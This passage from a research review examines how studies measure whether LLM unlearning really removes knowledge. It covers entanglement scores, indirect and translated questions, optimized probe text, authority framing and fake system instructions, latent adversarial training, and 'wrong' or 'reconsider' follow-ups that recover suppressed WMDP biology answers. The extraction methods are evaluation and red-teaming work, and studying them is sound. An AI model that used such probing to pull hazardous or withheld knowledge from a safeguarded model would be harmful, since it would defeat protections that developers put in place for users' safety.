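To test this, the researchers built a network for each subject. For Harry Potter, they took 1,296 characters, places, objects and events from the seven books and linked those that appear in the same chapters, giving 35,922 links. For the senators, they used Wikipedia articles and got 1,550 entities with 53,835 links. They then picked a set of central entities, $R$, for each network. The Harry Potter set contains the most prominent characters in the base prompts. The senators set contains the ten senators the prompts mention most often, plus the entities that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between others.

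The entanglement score of a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)}$$

where $N_x$ is the set of entities the prompt names, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often it names entity $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central entity.

In a prompt that mentions Harry, who is central, and one character a single link away from him, Harry contributes $0.85^0 = 1$ and the other character $0.85^1 = 0.85$, so the prompt scores 1.85. If the prompt also mentions two characters two links away, each adds $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, and the score rises to about 3.3.

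As the example shows, distance matters much less than the number of names. An entity two links away still counts 72% as much as a central one, and few entities can be much further away than that, because entities in the Harry Potter network have 55 links on average. The score is therefore close to a count of the names in the prompt.

The entanglement score is also a property of the prompt. Shah and colleagues often write about "entangled facts", but the formula doesn't include the fact the prompt asks for. "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" and "What colour is Draco Malfoy's hair?" get the same score, however well the model knows either answer.

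The study's leading example also doesn't fit its formula. The score of a Harry Potter prompt rises from 1.37 to 71.2 across the wordings, while recall rises from 0% to 23.3%. Each mention can contribute at most 1, so a score of 71.2 would take at least 72 mentions, far more than any ordinary question contains. The study's first version rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 100, and the 71.2 may be left over from that.

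By the researchers' own counts, the Harry Potter network has 4.3% of all possible links and the senators' network has 4.5%. They nevertheless describe the first as sparse and the second as dense, and treat the two subjects as a test of different structures. The same pattern appears in both subjects, so it isn't peculiar to fiction, but the densities are too similar to provide much evidence about the effect of density.

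### A correlation that changes sign

Shah and colleagues correlated the score with factual recall before and after unlearning. A correlation of +1 means that recall rises exactly linearly with the score, 0 means that there is no linear relationship, and −1 means that recall falls exactly linearly as the score rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in recall that the score accounts for.

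| Models | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | 15–26% |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 3–11% |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2–6% |

Before unlearning, prompts that name more entities get more factual answers. WHP weakens this correlation but leaves it positive, which fits the idea that WHP suppresses answers without removing the underlying associations. After GA+KL, the correlation is negative for all four models in both subjects. It is also negative within each of the four wordings, at about −0.2, so the sign doesn't depend on any one kind of appeal.

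The researchers argue that suppression alone would shrink the correlation toward zero but couldn't make it negative. They think a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on all those facts changes the same weights repeatedly and damages the well-connected fact most.

The positive correlations may have a simpler cause. Famous characters appear more often in the training data, so a prompt that names several of them probably concerns something the model has read many times. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, isolated the effect of frequency by training small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which they repeated ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn people's employers, using gradient ascent on question-and-answer pairs along with ordinary training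 on a retain set.

In Krishnan and colleagues' smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. When the same model completed a biography, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the people it had seen often. Frequency could therefore produce a positive correlation before unlearning and after WHP. It can't easily produce the negative correlation, because they also used gradient ascent, and the model retained frequent facts better.

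Shah and colleagues contrast their reversal with earlier work, in which they say well-known facts are always harder to remove. One paper they cite for that view, *The Silence of the Facts* (2026), has more mixed results. In it, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues sorted 11,600 questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and compared the models' answers directly with the correct ones, without language-model judges. In Google's Gemma 7B, gradient ascent lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.46 to 0.25 for rare facts but only from 0.91 to 0.85 for popular ones.

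On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the order was different. A measure of similarity to the correct answer dropped from 0.42 to 0.16 for popular facts and only from 0.41 to 0.31 for rare ones. Unlearning popular facts also did more damage to facts the model should have kept. Recall of those facts was 41%, compared with 87% after unlearning rare ones. So Borisiuk and colleagues had already found that gradient ascent damaged well-known facts more, at least in one model. This supports the reversal, and their study scored answers against a key. But page views measure how famous a subject is, and the entanglement score mostly counts names in a prompt, so the two findings may have different causes.

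### Rewriting prompts to change the score

To test whether naming more entities causes the change in recall or is only correlated with it, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts from each subject, adding names to the low-scoring ones and removing names from the high-scoring ones. They accepted a rewrite only if its score moved as intended and its meaning stayed the same according to an automatic comparison. They then ran the new prompts through the same unlearned models.

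| Change to the prompt | Recall after WHP | Recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Adding names raised recall sharply in the WHP models and lowered it in the GA+KL models, and removing names had the opposite effects. All four changes were in the direction expected from the correlations. The researchers call this their central evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying structure of knowledge and not just on the output.

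The starting values fit less well with the negative correlation, which implies that high-scoring prompts should have lower recall than low-scoring ones under GA+KL. Before any rewriting, though, their recall was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the low-scoring prompts. The selected prompts may be unusual in some way, but as they stand these numbers contradict the correlation the experiment is supposed to explain.

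The rewrites changed the prompts' content as well as their scores. One low-scoring prompt reads "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." The new version names the spell, puts Harry and Ron beside her, and sets the scene at Grimmauld Place during the Battle of the Seven Potters, although in the books that battle takes place in the air above Surrey.

In one original prompt, Senator Ted Kennedy votes against an unnamed bill because of its cost. The rewrite identifies the bill as the 2003 Medicare act, changes his reasons, and lists three senators as voting with him, including Paul Wellstone, who died in 2002. Both rewrites passed the meaning check, even though they add new claims, some of them false.

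The printed examples are all complete statements rather than questions, and the model continues from them. Given the Medicare prompt, a model can write about Kennedy, Medicare and the Senate just by staying on topic, and a judge that isn't shown the prompt may count much of this as factual. The prompt "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation" gives it almost nothing specific to repeat. Repeating details from the prompt could explain much of the rise from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP, and the fall from 0.74 to 0.12.

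The scoring could also explain the GA+KL results. A prompt full of wizards' names resembles the text that GA+KL made unlikely, so it may trigger garbled output, which the judge would mark as fabricated. A prompt about "several students" in "a hidden room" looks like ordinary text, so the model can continue it coherently with statements that are true in general, and the judge can mark them as factual even if they have nothing to do with Harry Potter. This would produce the negative correlation even if unlearning did no extra damage to well-connected facts.

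The result is also hard to explain as destroyed knowledge. If GA+KL had erased the facts behind the high-scoring prompts, no rewording could have recovered them, yet removing names raised recall from 0.37 to 0.62. Either the facts were still in the weights and the names blocked access to them, or the judges were counting something other than those facts.

A cleaner experiment would keep the question and add irrelevant names, for instance by asking for Draco's house in a sentence that also mentions Hagrid and Dobby. The evaluator would check whether the answer contains "Slytherin" and give the same prompts to a model that was never trained on the books.

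### Deference or extra names

Authority prompts tend to name more entities. If Malfoy and Hogwarts are each one link from a central character, the direct question about Draco's house scores 0.85, and the version addressed to a Hogwarts records official scores 1.70. Authority wording might therefore work only because it mentions more of the wizarding world.

Shah and colleagues tried to separate the effect of authority from that of the entanglement score with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Authority has a negative coefficient, which means that an authority prompt does worse than a direct prompt with the same score. The gain from authority prompts seems to come with the extra names they contain. This counts against the claim in the paper's first version that language models, like people, defer to authority figures.

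That explanation works for WHP, where higher scores go with more recall, but not for GA+KL, where they go with less. Authority prompts have the highest scores on average, so under GA+KL they should do worse than direct questions. Yet authority wording raised Llama-3.1-8B's recall on Harry Potter from 16.0% to 33.0%. Neither the extra names nor the negative authority coefficient can explain that increase.

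Shah and colleagues don't resolve the conflict. Their regression estimates a single authority effect for WHP and GA+KL because it has no term that lets the effect of a wording differ between them. Authority might help under GA+KL and hurt under WHP, but the regression would show only the combined effect. The wording may also change the style of the answer. A model addressed as a records official might write a longer, more formal reply with more checkable statements, which would score higher under the judges' instruction whether or not it mentioned Slytherin.

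Four prompts would be enough to separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of the extra name for a given fact: the direct question, the same question with "at Hogwarts" added, an appeal to authority that names nobody, and an appeal that mentions Hogwarts. If only the prompts with the extra name raise the number of correct answers, the name is responsible. If the appeal that names nobody gets more correct answers than the direct question, the appeal itself has some effect. An evaluator would need to repeat the test for each unlearning method and for many facts.

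### Predicting which prompts will leak

An evaluator can calculate the entanglement score before unlearning because it depends only on the prompt and the network. Shah and colleagues combine it with other measures in a model that predicts which prompts will still get factual answers after unlearning, so that evaluators can find the riskiest prompts with little effort and test those first.

They measure the predictor's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen leaking prompt above a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't leak. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On prompts held back from its training, the predictor reached an AUC of up to 0.834. The AUC fell to 0.69 when they trained it on Harry Potter and tested it on the senators, and to 0.65 when they did the reverse.

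The predictor's accuracy was 76% within the same subjects and 59% to 64% across them. The lower figures are probably closer to what a developer would get with a new subject. Every base prompt appears in four wordings, so unless the researchers kept all four together when they split the data, the predictor trained on rewordings of its test prompts. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the prompts leak. If a quarter did, a predictor that always answered "no leak" would be right 75% of the time.

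The network measures predict little on their own. Apart from the entanglement score, three of those in the predictor each reach an AUC of only about 0.51, and the entanglement score correlates so closely with them (0.97 or 0.98) that it is unlikely to do much better. The reason may be that the analysis pools the two unlearning methods, since a high score goes with more recall after WHP and less after GA+KL. Ranking prompts by this score therefore requires knowing which method the developer will use. The predictor was also trained on the same judges' percentages, so it may be picking out prompts that lead to verifiable-sounding text, whether or not that text contains the forgotten fact.

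## Asking indirectly, step by step or in another language

A persuasively framed question still asks for the fact outright. An evaluator can also ask about something close to the fact and see whether the answer reveals it. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct, indirect and implied questions, each of which could test whether a model still knows that Harry Potter went to Hogwarts.

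| Type | Question | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which school did Harry Potter attend? | Hogwarts |
| Indirect | What subjects did Harry study in his first year? | Charms, Potions and Transfiguration |
| Implied | Where was Harry's dormitory? | In Gryffindor Tower |

A direct question asks for the fact itself, while an indirect question asks for related information that hints at it. The answer to an implied question lets the reader infer the fact. For example, a reader who learns that a boy sleeps in Gryffindor's tower can infer that he goes to Hogwarts, because Gryffindor is a Hogwarts house. Indirect and implied questions are not sharply distinct, and a model can answer either kind without writing the word "Hogwarts".

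### Why forgetting may not carry over

Most unlearning methods train on particular strings of text, so the forgetting may not extend to questions that call for different strings. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested this by asking for the same facts about 200 famous people in different formats and measuring how much unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer in each.

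Training a model to refuse questions about a person lowered that probability by 58% on plain questions, which resemble the training examples, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about the person lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple choice.

Suppose gradient ascent has made a model unlikely to answer "1947" when asked what year Stephen King was born. In a multiple-choice test where 1947 is option A, the model only has to write "A". The training didn't make that letter less likely, so the model can still choose it if some link between King and 1947 survives.

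The multiple-choice format accounts for part of the difference, because the right answer is among the options and a model that has forgotten everything still gives its letter a probability of about 25%. But if the model started at 90%, complete forgetting would lower the probability to 25%, a relative drop of 72%, so drops of 5% and 20% are still small.

Wang, Jing and colleagues, in *Erasing Without Remembering*, found similar failures across 15 unlearning methods and three datasets. The unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers, and their intermediate layers still held the target facts. Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning a fact should also cover its reversed form and anything that follows from it in one reasoning step.

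### Questions built from a chain of reasoning

Sinha and colleagues generate their questions with a second language model, one that has not unlearned the Harry Potter books. They prompt it to work out step by step where Harry Potter studied, and it produces a chain of statements: Harry is a young wizard, he attends a school for wizards, the school is Hogwarts, Hogwarts is in Scotland, and so on. Each statement becomes the source of new questions. Software removes near-duplicates, and people check the rest and list telltale words such as "Gryffindor" and "Dumbledore". The unlearned model then answers the finished questions, without having to reason step by step itself.

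For direct and indirect questions, the researchers searched the answer for words that would reveal the fact. For implied questions, a GPT model scored the answer 1 if it showed or suggested a connection between the two halves of the fact, such as Harry and Hogwarts, and 0 otherwise.

They tested four unlearning methods on Llama and Mistral models: RMU, WHP, Opt-Out and UnStar. For WHP, they cite a later reworking by other researchers. Opt-Out mostly produces refusals, and UnStar trains the model on false alternatives, such as Harry attending "Magical Academy". The table shows the percentage of Harry Potter questions they counted as bringing back forgotten knowledge.

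| Method and model | Direct | Implied | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out, Llama | 62.5 | 35 | 20 | 43 |
| Opt-Out, Mistral | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| WHP, Llama | 27.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 34 |
| WHP, Mistral (probably) | 62.5 | 57.5 | 15 | 51 |
| UnStar, Mistral | 15 | 17.5 | 0 | 13 |

According to the paper's abstract, 62.5% of the generated prompts retrieved forgotten facts from the Llama model after WHP, but the results table gives a total of 34% for that model. The number 62.5 appears twice elsewhere, both times for direct questions. One case is Opt-Out on Llama, where it is next to the 50% that the abstract also quotes, for knowledge the model should have kept but didn't.

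The other case is a column of the WHP table that is labelled as wrongly suppressed knowledge in Llama but probably holds Mistral's recovery rates. According to the text, WHP suppresses no such knowledge, and a number from this column is a recovery rate for Mistral.

The totals fit a test with 40 direct, 40 implied and 20 indirect questions, so 62.5% would be 25 of the 40 direct questions. This is a share of questions, not facts, since many questions are based on the same fact. An answer counts if it contains a telltale word.

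Roundabout questions had no general advantage. Direct questions worked best against Opt-Out on both models and probably against WHP on Mistral. Indirect questions did best against WHP on Llama, but the difference (8 of 20 questions versus 11 of 40) could easily be due to chance. A low leak rate also does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten. Opt-Out on Mistral leaked on only 10% of indirect questions about Harry, but it also failed 95% of indirect questions about Hermione Granger, whom it was supposed to remember.

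RMU is not in the table because Sinha and colleagues give it a 100% failure rate for every type of question, and this rate includes gibberish, which doesn't leak unlearned knowledge. In their example, the RMU model answers a question about Platform 9¾ with a long list of frogs and birds.

Some printed replies are better evidence than the percentages. When asked about Harry's first-year subjects, the Opt-Out model replied that it had no access to this information and then listed four Hogwarts subjects. When the researchers asked the WHP model for the name of the school where Harry was sorted, it replied that it didn't know of any school called "Hogwarts". The question hadn't mentioned Hogwarts, so the reply contained the answer.

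Other questions do name Hogwarts or Gryffindor, so a model can produce a telltale word just by repeating the question. Sinha and colleagues had no retrained reference model to show how much this raised the scores.

### Reworded questions about invented authors

Gupta and colleagues compared their success rates with Forget Quality, the $p$-value from TOFU's comparison with a retrained reference model (higher is better). They removed knowledge of two authors from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO: SimNPO, which simplifies NPO's objective, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers.

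A judge model scored each reply between 0 and 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table shows Forget Quality and the percentage of replies that leaked for four of the eight prompt styles, and the average over all eight.

| Method | Forget Quality | Nearly plain | Multiple choice | Step by step | Completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
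| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

All four unlearning methods pass the standard test, yet their leak rates are close to the original model's 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt recovers knowledge that a plain question does not, but nearly plain prompts, which add little more than a request for the full factual answer, already produce leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%. Rates are 2.5 to 10 points higher with appeals to authority and fake system instructions. With step-by-step prompts, they are 15 to 20 points lower for three of the methods and the same for RMU.

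The different measures may therefore explain much of the contrast. Forget Quality compares the probabilities that two models give to prepared answers, while the leak rate scores what one model writes. A comparison on 40 questions can also miss a moderate difference. To isolate the effect of the wording, Gupta and colleagues would have had to score the replies to the original questions with the same judge.

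The style names also don't reliably describe the prompts. In the printed examples, the step-by-step prompt became a request for a summary after rewriting, and the multiple-choice prompt lists no options.

The judge makes mistakes in both directions. In a check of ten replies, a person who couldn't see the judge's scores agreed with seven of its decisions. One unlearned model wrote that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this reply a score of 0.739, possibly because the sentence had a familiar form.

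The researchers point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because ROUGE-L also gives credit to a wrong answer that has the right sentence structure.

Some of the leaks are nevertheless beyond doubt. When asked how an invented author's parents' professions had influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence from the forget set exactly, which it could not have done by guessing. By contrast, the judge gave 0.953 to a reply that correctly identified an author named Basil as male, which a model not trained on any facts about him would probably also get right. Gupta and colleagues had a retrained reference model, but they used it only for Forget Quality and never tested it on the changed prompts.

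### Translated questions

In the same study, Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and posed them to the four unlearned models. They checked the 280 translations by translating them back, and rejected one. Of the 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, 10% for every method, followed by Spanish at 5%. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

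The researchers used a different scorer for these replies, counting a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answer was above 0.3. The paper doesn't mention translating the replies into English first. If they were compared directly with the English answers, a correct reply in Arabic script would share no words with the answer and score zero.

A wrong reply in German could still pass. Suppose the model answered "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Paris, Frankreich, geboren" (he was born in Paris, France), when the English answer says he was born in Kuwait City. Both answers contain his name and the word "in", and those matches alone bring the score to nearly 0.5.

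So the differences between languages may only reflect how many words each shares with English. The low overall rate doesn't show that the facts can't be recovered in other languages. In a better test, someone who reads the language would check each reply for the fact itself, and the original model and the reference would be asked the same translated questions.

### Probes found by automated search

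An evaluator can have software search for text that draws out more knowledge when added to existing questions. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) did this with 250 of the WHP prompts and the question of who Harry Potter is. The search kept adjusting the text added after each prompt until the reply contained a correct Harry Potter reference that wasn't in the prompt, or it ran out of attempts.

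The researchers tried WHP, GA, NPO and task vectors. The task vector method trains a model further on the books, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. GA and NPO ruined the models' ability to write, so the results cover only WHP and task vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew out at least one reference.

| Model | Original, no probe | WHP, before → after probe | Task vectors, before → after probe |
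|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 → 8.4 | 0.4 → 4.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 → 53.4 | 29.1 → 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 → 67.3 | 45.8 → 84.9 |

The paper prints 0.04 where the table has 0.4, but a single prompt out of 251 is already 0.4%.

The increases are large in the two models that already leaked the most, but the measure counts any correct reference, even if it doesn't answer the question. In one printed example, the WHP model writes that all four balls in Quidditch are "Quaffles". Only one is a Quaffle, but "Quaffles" is on the scorer's list of acceptable references.

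The search also steers the model toward the subject by favouring text that makes it more likely to open its reply by introducing Harry Potter as a famous wizard. The added text may not contain any answers, but it changes what the model is likely to write about. This could explain why Llama-3.1-8B leaks more often with a probe after WHP (67.3%) than the original model does without one (54.6%).

To and Le don't report results from probing the original models, so the upper limit is missing. They had a model that had never trained on the books but used it only for a different forgetting score. Probing it would have shown how often the search can extract famous names from a model that learned about Harry Potter only from other sources.

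Those other sources could matter a lot. Eldan and Russinovich described the leaks they found in their own WHP model as "wikipedia-level knowledge", which people can have without reading the books. Their forget set left out material about things such as merchandise and the theme park, and they suspected this was why the leaks remained. To and Le's forget set includes discussions and blog posts as well as the books, but a count of correct names still can't distinguish knowledge of the novels from general knowledge of the series.

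*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated tests of a model with a component, called a sink, that its developers can switch off to remove what the model learned from the Harry Potter books. The researchers calculated the ratio of the length of the book text the model reproduced to the length of the shortest prompt they could find to elicit it. A longer prompt can supply more of the text itself, so dividing by prompt length gives less weight to text that needs a longer prompt. With the sink off, the model's ratios were comparable to those of a model retrained from scratch without the books.

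### Training against disturbed activations

No developer can train a model against every possible rewording of a prompt, but a different prompt can bring back an answer only by changing the model's activations. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, Yuan, Jin and colleagues therefore train the model to withhold the answer even when its activations are disturbed. They call this method latent adversarial unlearning, and it responds to automated searches for text that makes an unlearned model give forgotten answers.

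Training alternates between an attack and a defence. In the attack, the procedure takes questions from the forget set and adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations at layer 4. It adjusts $\delta$ for six steps to make the forgotten answer as likely as possible, while keeping the vector's length within a limit $\kappa$. In the defence, it leaves $\delta$ in place and changes the weights to make the answer unlikely again. With gradient ascent as the underlying method, the objective is

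$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,\delta)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,\delta)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after prompt $x$ with the vector added. Without $\delta$, this is ordinary gradient ascent. Yuan and colleagues call this version AdvGA and the corresponding version of NPO AdvNPO.

They tested both on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, and scored how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. "Neighbouring" facts are closely related facts that the model should keep. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

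| Model | All forget questions | Forget questions with adversarial wording | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| GA | 68.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 63.3 |

AdvNPO removes more than 60% of the overlap that NPO leaves, and it works about as well on adversarial wording as on the forget set as a whole. General ability hardly drops, with the reasoning score falling from 40.5 to 39.3 and factuality staying at about 57. But the score on neighbouring facts falls another 12 points, after NPO had already lowered it by about 12.

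AdvGA did much more damage to Llama-3.1-8B. The score for neighbouring facts was 24.3, compared with 41.4 under ordinary gradient ascent, and factuality was 28.8, compared with 48.7. These results don't match the abstract, which reports a loss of neighbouring knowledge under 11.6% and almost no effect on general ability.

Yuan and colleagues' automated attack raised the scores of the AdvNPO models about half as much as those of ordinary NPO models. The attack used the test questions themselves to prepare its added text, so that text may have supplied some of the answers that raised scores in both groups. The RWKU tests also have no retrained reference model for comparison.

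No one seems to have independently tested AdvGA or AdvNPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AGTAO*, comparing their own method with a related form of latent adversarial training on TOFU. They used an index that combines several measures of how much of the forgotten material a model can still produce. The related method scored 0.05, compared with 0.14 for RMU, but its general ability was only 0.41, compared with 0.58 for a retrained reference model.

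The reference model scored 0.29 on the index even though it had never seen the forgotten authors. A score of 0.05 is well below that, so the training had made the model worse at these questions than one that never learned the facts.

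## Telling the model that its answer is wrong

An evaluator can also leave a question unchanged, let the model answer, and then object to the answer. Chatbot users often do this because they see a mistake or want the model to check its reply. Pan and Wang tested whether such objections bring back unlearned facts in two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-Beta. They used the biology and computer security parts of WMDP.

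They unlearned each model with GA and NPO, each run alone, with the KL penalty, or with ordinary training on the retain set, which they label GD for gradient descent. The retain set came from Wikidata, a public database of general facts. For RMU they used models that other researchers had released, so differences between RMU and the other methods may partly reflect how well each team tuned its models.

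The instructions are to answer with a single letter, and Pan and Wang score the letter the model ranks highest, as is usual for WMDP.

### Three second turns

Suppose an evaluator asks a model which Hogwarts house Draco Malfoy was in. The options are (A) Gryffindor, (B) Hufflepuff, (C) Ravenclaw and (D) Slytherin, and the model picks B. The evaluator can follow up in three ways.

| Second turn | Content of the message | Letters that count |
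|---|---|---|
| Wrong, answer again | B is wrong; give the correct letter | A, B, C, D |
| Wrong, first choice barred | The same | A, C, D |
| Reconsider | Think again and give the best answer | A, B, C, D |

The evaluator sends the "wrong" message only after a wrong answer, so this message can raise accuracy but never lower it. The "reconsider" message follows every answer, so it can raise or lower accuracy. To bar a first choice of B, the evaluator ignores the score for B and leaves the text the model reads unchanged. If the model would have repeated B, its next-highest-scoring option counts as its answer instead.

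Pan and Wang suggest that asking the model to correct its answer may trigger additional reasoning that gets around the suppression. But the model replies with only one letter, so it can't reason in writing, and any additional reasoning would have to happen while it processes the longer prompt.

### What guessing alone would score

Suppose a model that has forgotten everything guesses on four-option questions and gets 25% right. If it is told each time it is wrong, and then picks at random among the other three options, it corrects a third of the remaining 75%, and its score rises to 50%.

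Some models often repeat the answer that the evaluator has just rejected. If $R_1$ is the share of correct first answers and $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the model changes, guessing gives

$$\text{chance} = R_1 + (1-R_1)\,\frac{c}{3}$$

Llama-GA got 25.0% right at first and changed 58.1% of its wrong answers, so its chance score is $0.250 + 0.750 \times 0.581/3$, or about 39.5%. It scored 59.2%. The next table gives the biology results in percent, with chance scores calculated from the switching rates that Pan and Wang report.

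| Model | First answer | After "wrong" | Chance after "wrong" | Misses corrected, first choice barred | After "reconsider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 77.9 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama, GA | 25.0 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama, GA+KL | 25.8 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
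| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, GA | 24.9 | 71.6 | 49.6 | 62.2 | 28.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 39.6 | 59.1 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |

After a "wrong" message, the GA and NPO models beat chance by 15 to 24 points. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of each score is under 1.5 points, so luck can't explain these margins. The RMU models score within a point of chance. Llama-RMU rises from 26.9% to 31.9%, but a model that guessed at random and switched answers as often would have gained almost as much, so the rise is little evidence of a leak.

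*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an answer key can inflate scores on second answers, even in ordinary models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on a test of common-sense questions. When the researchers used the key to stop it from revising correct answers, its score rose to 89.7%. When they had it review all its answers without the key, its score fell to 38.1% after one round.

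### How much knowledge the GA models kept

Every model has to switch because its first choice is barred, so guessing among the remaining options would correct a third of the misses. Llama-GA corrected 67.5%, and the original Llama corrected 48.9%. The original does worse because it misses only a third of the questions, presumably the hardest ones, while Llama-GA misses three quarters, including many easy ones. Pan and Wang read a lower figure on this measure as a sign of more thorough suppression, but by that standard the original Llama would have forgotten more than Llama-GA.

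A fairer comparison is with an imaginary model that kept all of the original's knowledge but picked its first answer at random. Consider the questions it misses. The original's favourite answer would be correct on 66.9% of them. On the other 33.1%, the favourite is wrong, and one time in three it is also the letter that the evaluator has barred. The model then falls back on its next choice, which is right 48.9% of the time. Altogether it would correct

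$$0.669 + 0.331 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.489 \approx 0.72$$

or 72% of its misses. Llama-GA's 67.5% is much closer to this than to the 33% expected from guessing. By this rough measure, gradient ascent removed very little of what the model could use to answer biology questions, although its first answers were no better than chance.

The RMU models did much worse when they could not repeat their first choice. Llama-RMU corrected 36.8% of its misses, about two standard errors above the one-third expected by chance, and Zephyr-RMU corrected 34.9%, which is within sampling error of chance. Llama's small excess could come from surviving knowledge or from questions whose wording makes the answer easy to guess.

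### Asking the model to reconsider

To tell a model truthfully that it is wrong, the asker has to know that its answer is wrong, and someone trying to recover a forgotten fact usually doesn't. They could reply "wrong" to every answer, but this would also lead the model to abandon correct ones, and Pan and Wang didn't test it. Asking the model to reconsider doesn't require knowing whether its answer is right, so it is closer to what a real user could do.

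If a model that answers 25% of questions correctly changes some of its answers at random, it will on average lose as many correct answers as it gains, so its expected score stays at 25% however often it switches.

Llama-NPO's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. It changed only 26.0% of its answers, so at least 88% of the changes must have been from wrong to right to produce a net gain of 22.9 points. If it had switched at random, about 25% of the changes would have been from wrong to right. This gain is harder to dismiss than the results of the "wrong" message, because the evaluator didn't tell the model which answers to change.

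Ordinary models tend to do worse when someone questions their answers. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that performance dropped when a simulated user challenged a model's answer, usually with a short question like the paper's title, and then asked for a final answer. Huang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's score on the common-sense test fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5% when they asked it to review its answer, depending on how they worded the request. They suggest that a well-designed first prompt already gets the model's best answer, so asking for a review can only distract the model.

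The original Llama and Zephyr models fit this pattern, losing 1.4 and 7.5 points on biology. The Llama models unlearned with GA and NPO gained 16 to 27 points, which suggests that they could answer much better than they first did.

The result depends heavily on the model. A "reconsider" message barely raised Zephyr-NPO's score, from 24.7% to 25.1%, because the model changed only 1.2% of its answers. After a "wrong" message, the same model scored 54.3%, compared with 39.6% expected by chance, so an evaluator who tried only "reconsider" would have missed the effect. Adding ordinary training on the retain set made Zephyr-NPO's score easier to change, and that version went from 25.5% to 36.6%.

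A model can change its answers without recovering knowledge. Zephyr-RMU changed 37.8% of its answers after the "reconsider" prompt, and its score fell from 32.1% to 29.2%. Random switching at that rate would have lowered it to about 28.5%. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) also found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that RMU models often answer the same multiple-choice question differently when asked twice.

Gu and colleagues ran a related test on free-text answers. They took a model unlearned with RMU, trained it further to admit when it didn't know something, and asked it about WMDP biology. It declined to answer 63.4% of the questions at first, but only 26.2% both at first and after a mild follow-up. They counted refusals, not correct answers, so the result shows that the refusals were unstable, but the model may have made up the answers it then gave.

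### Computer security, and models that don't budge

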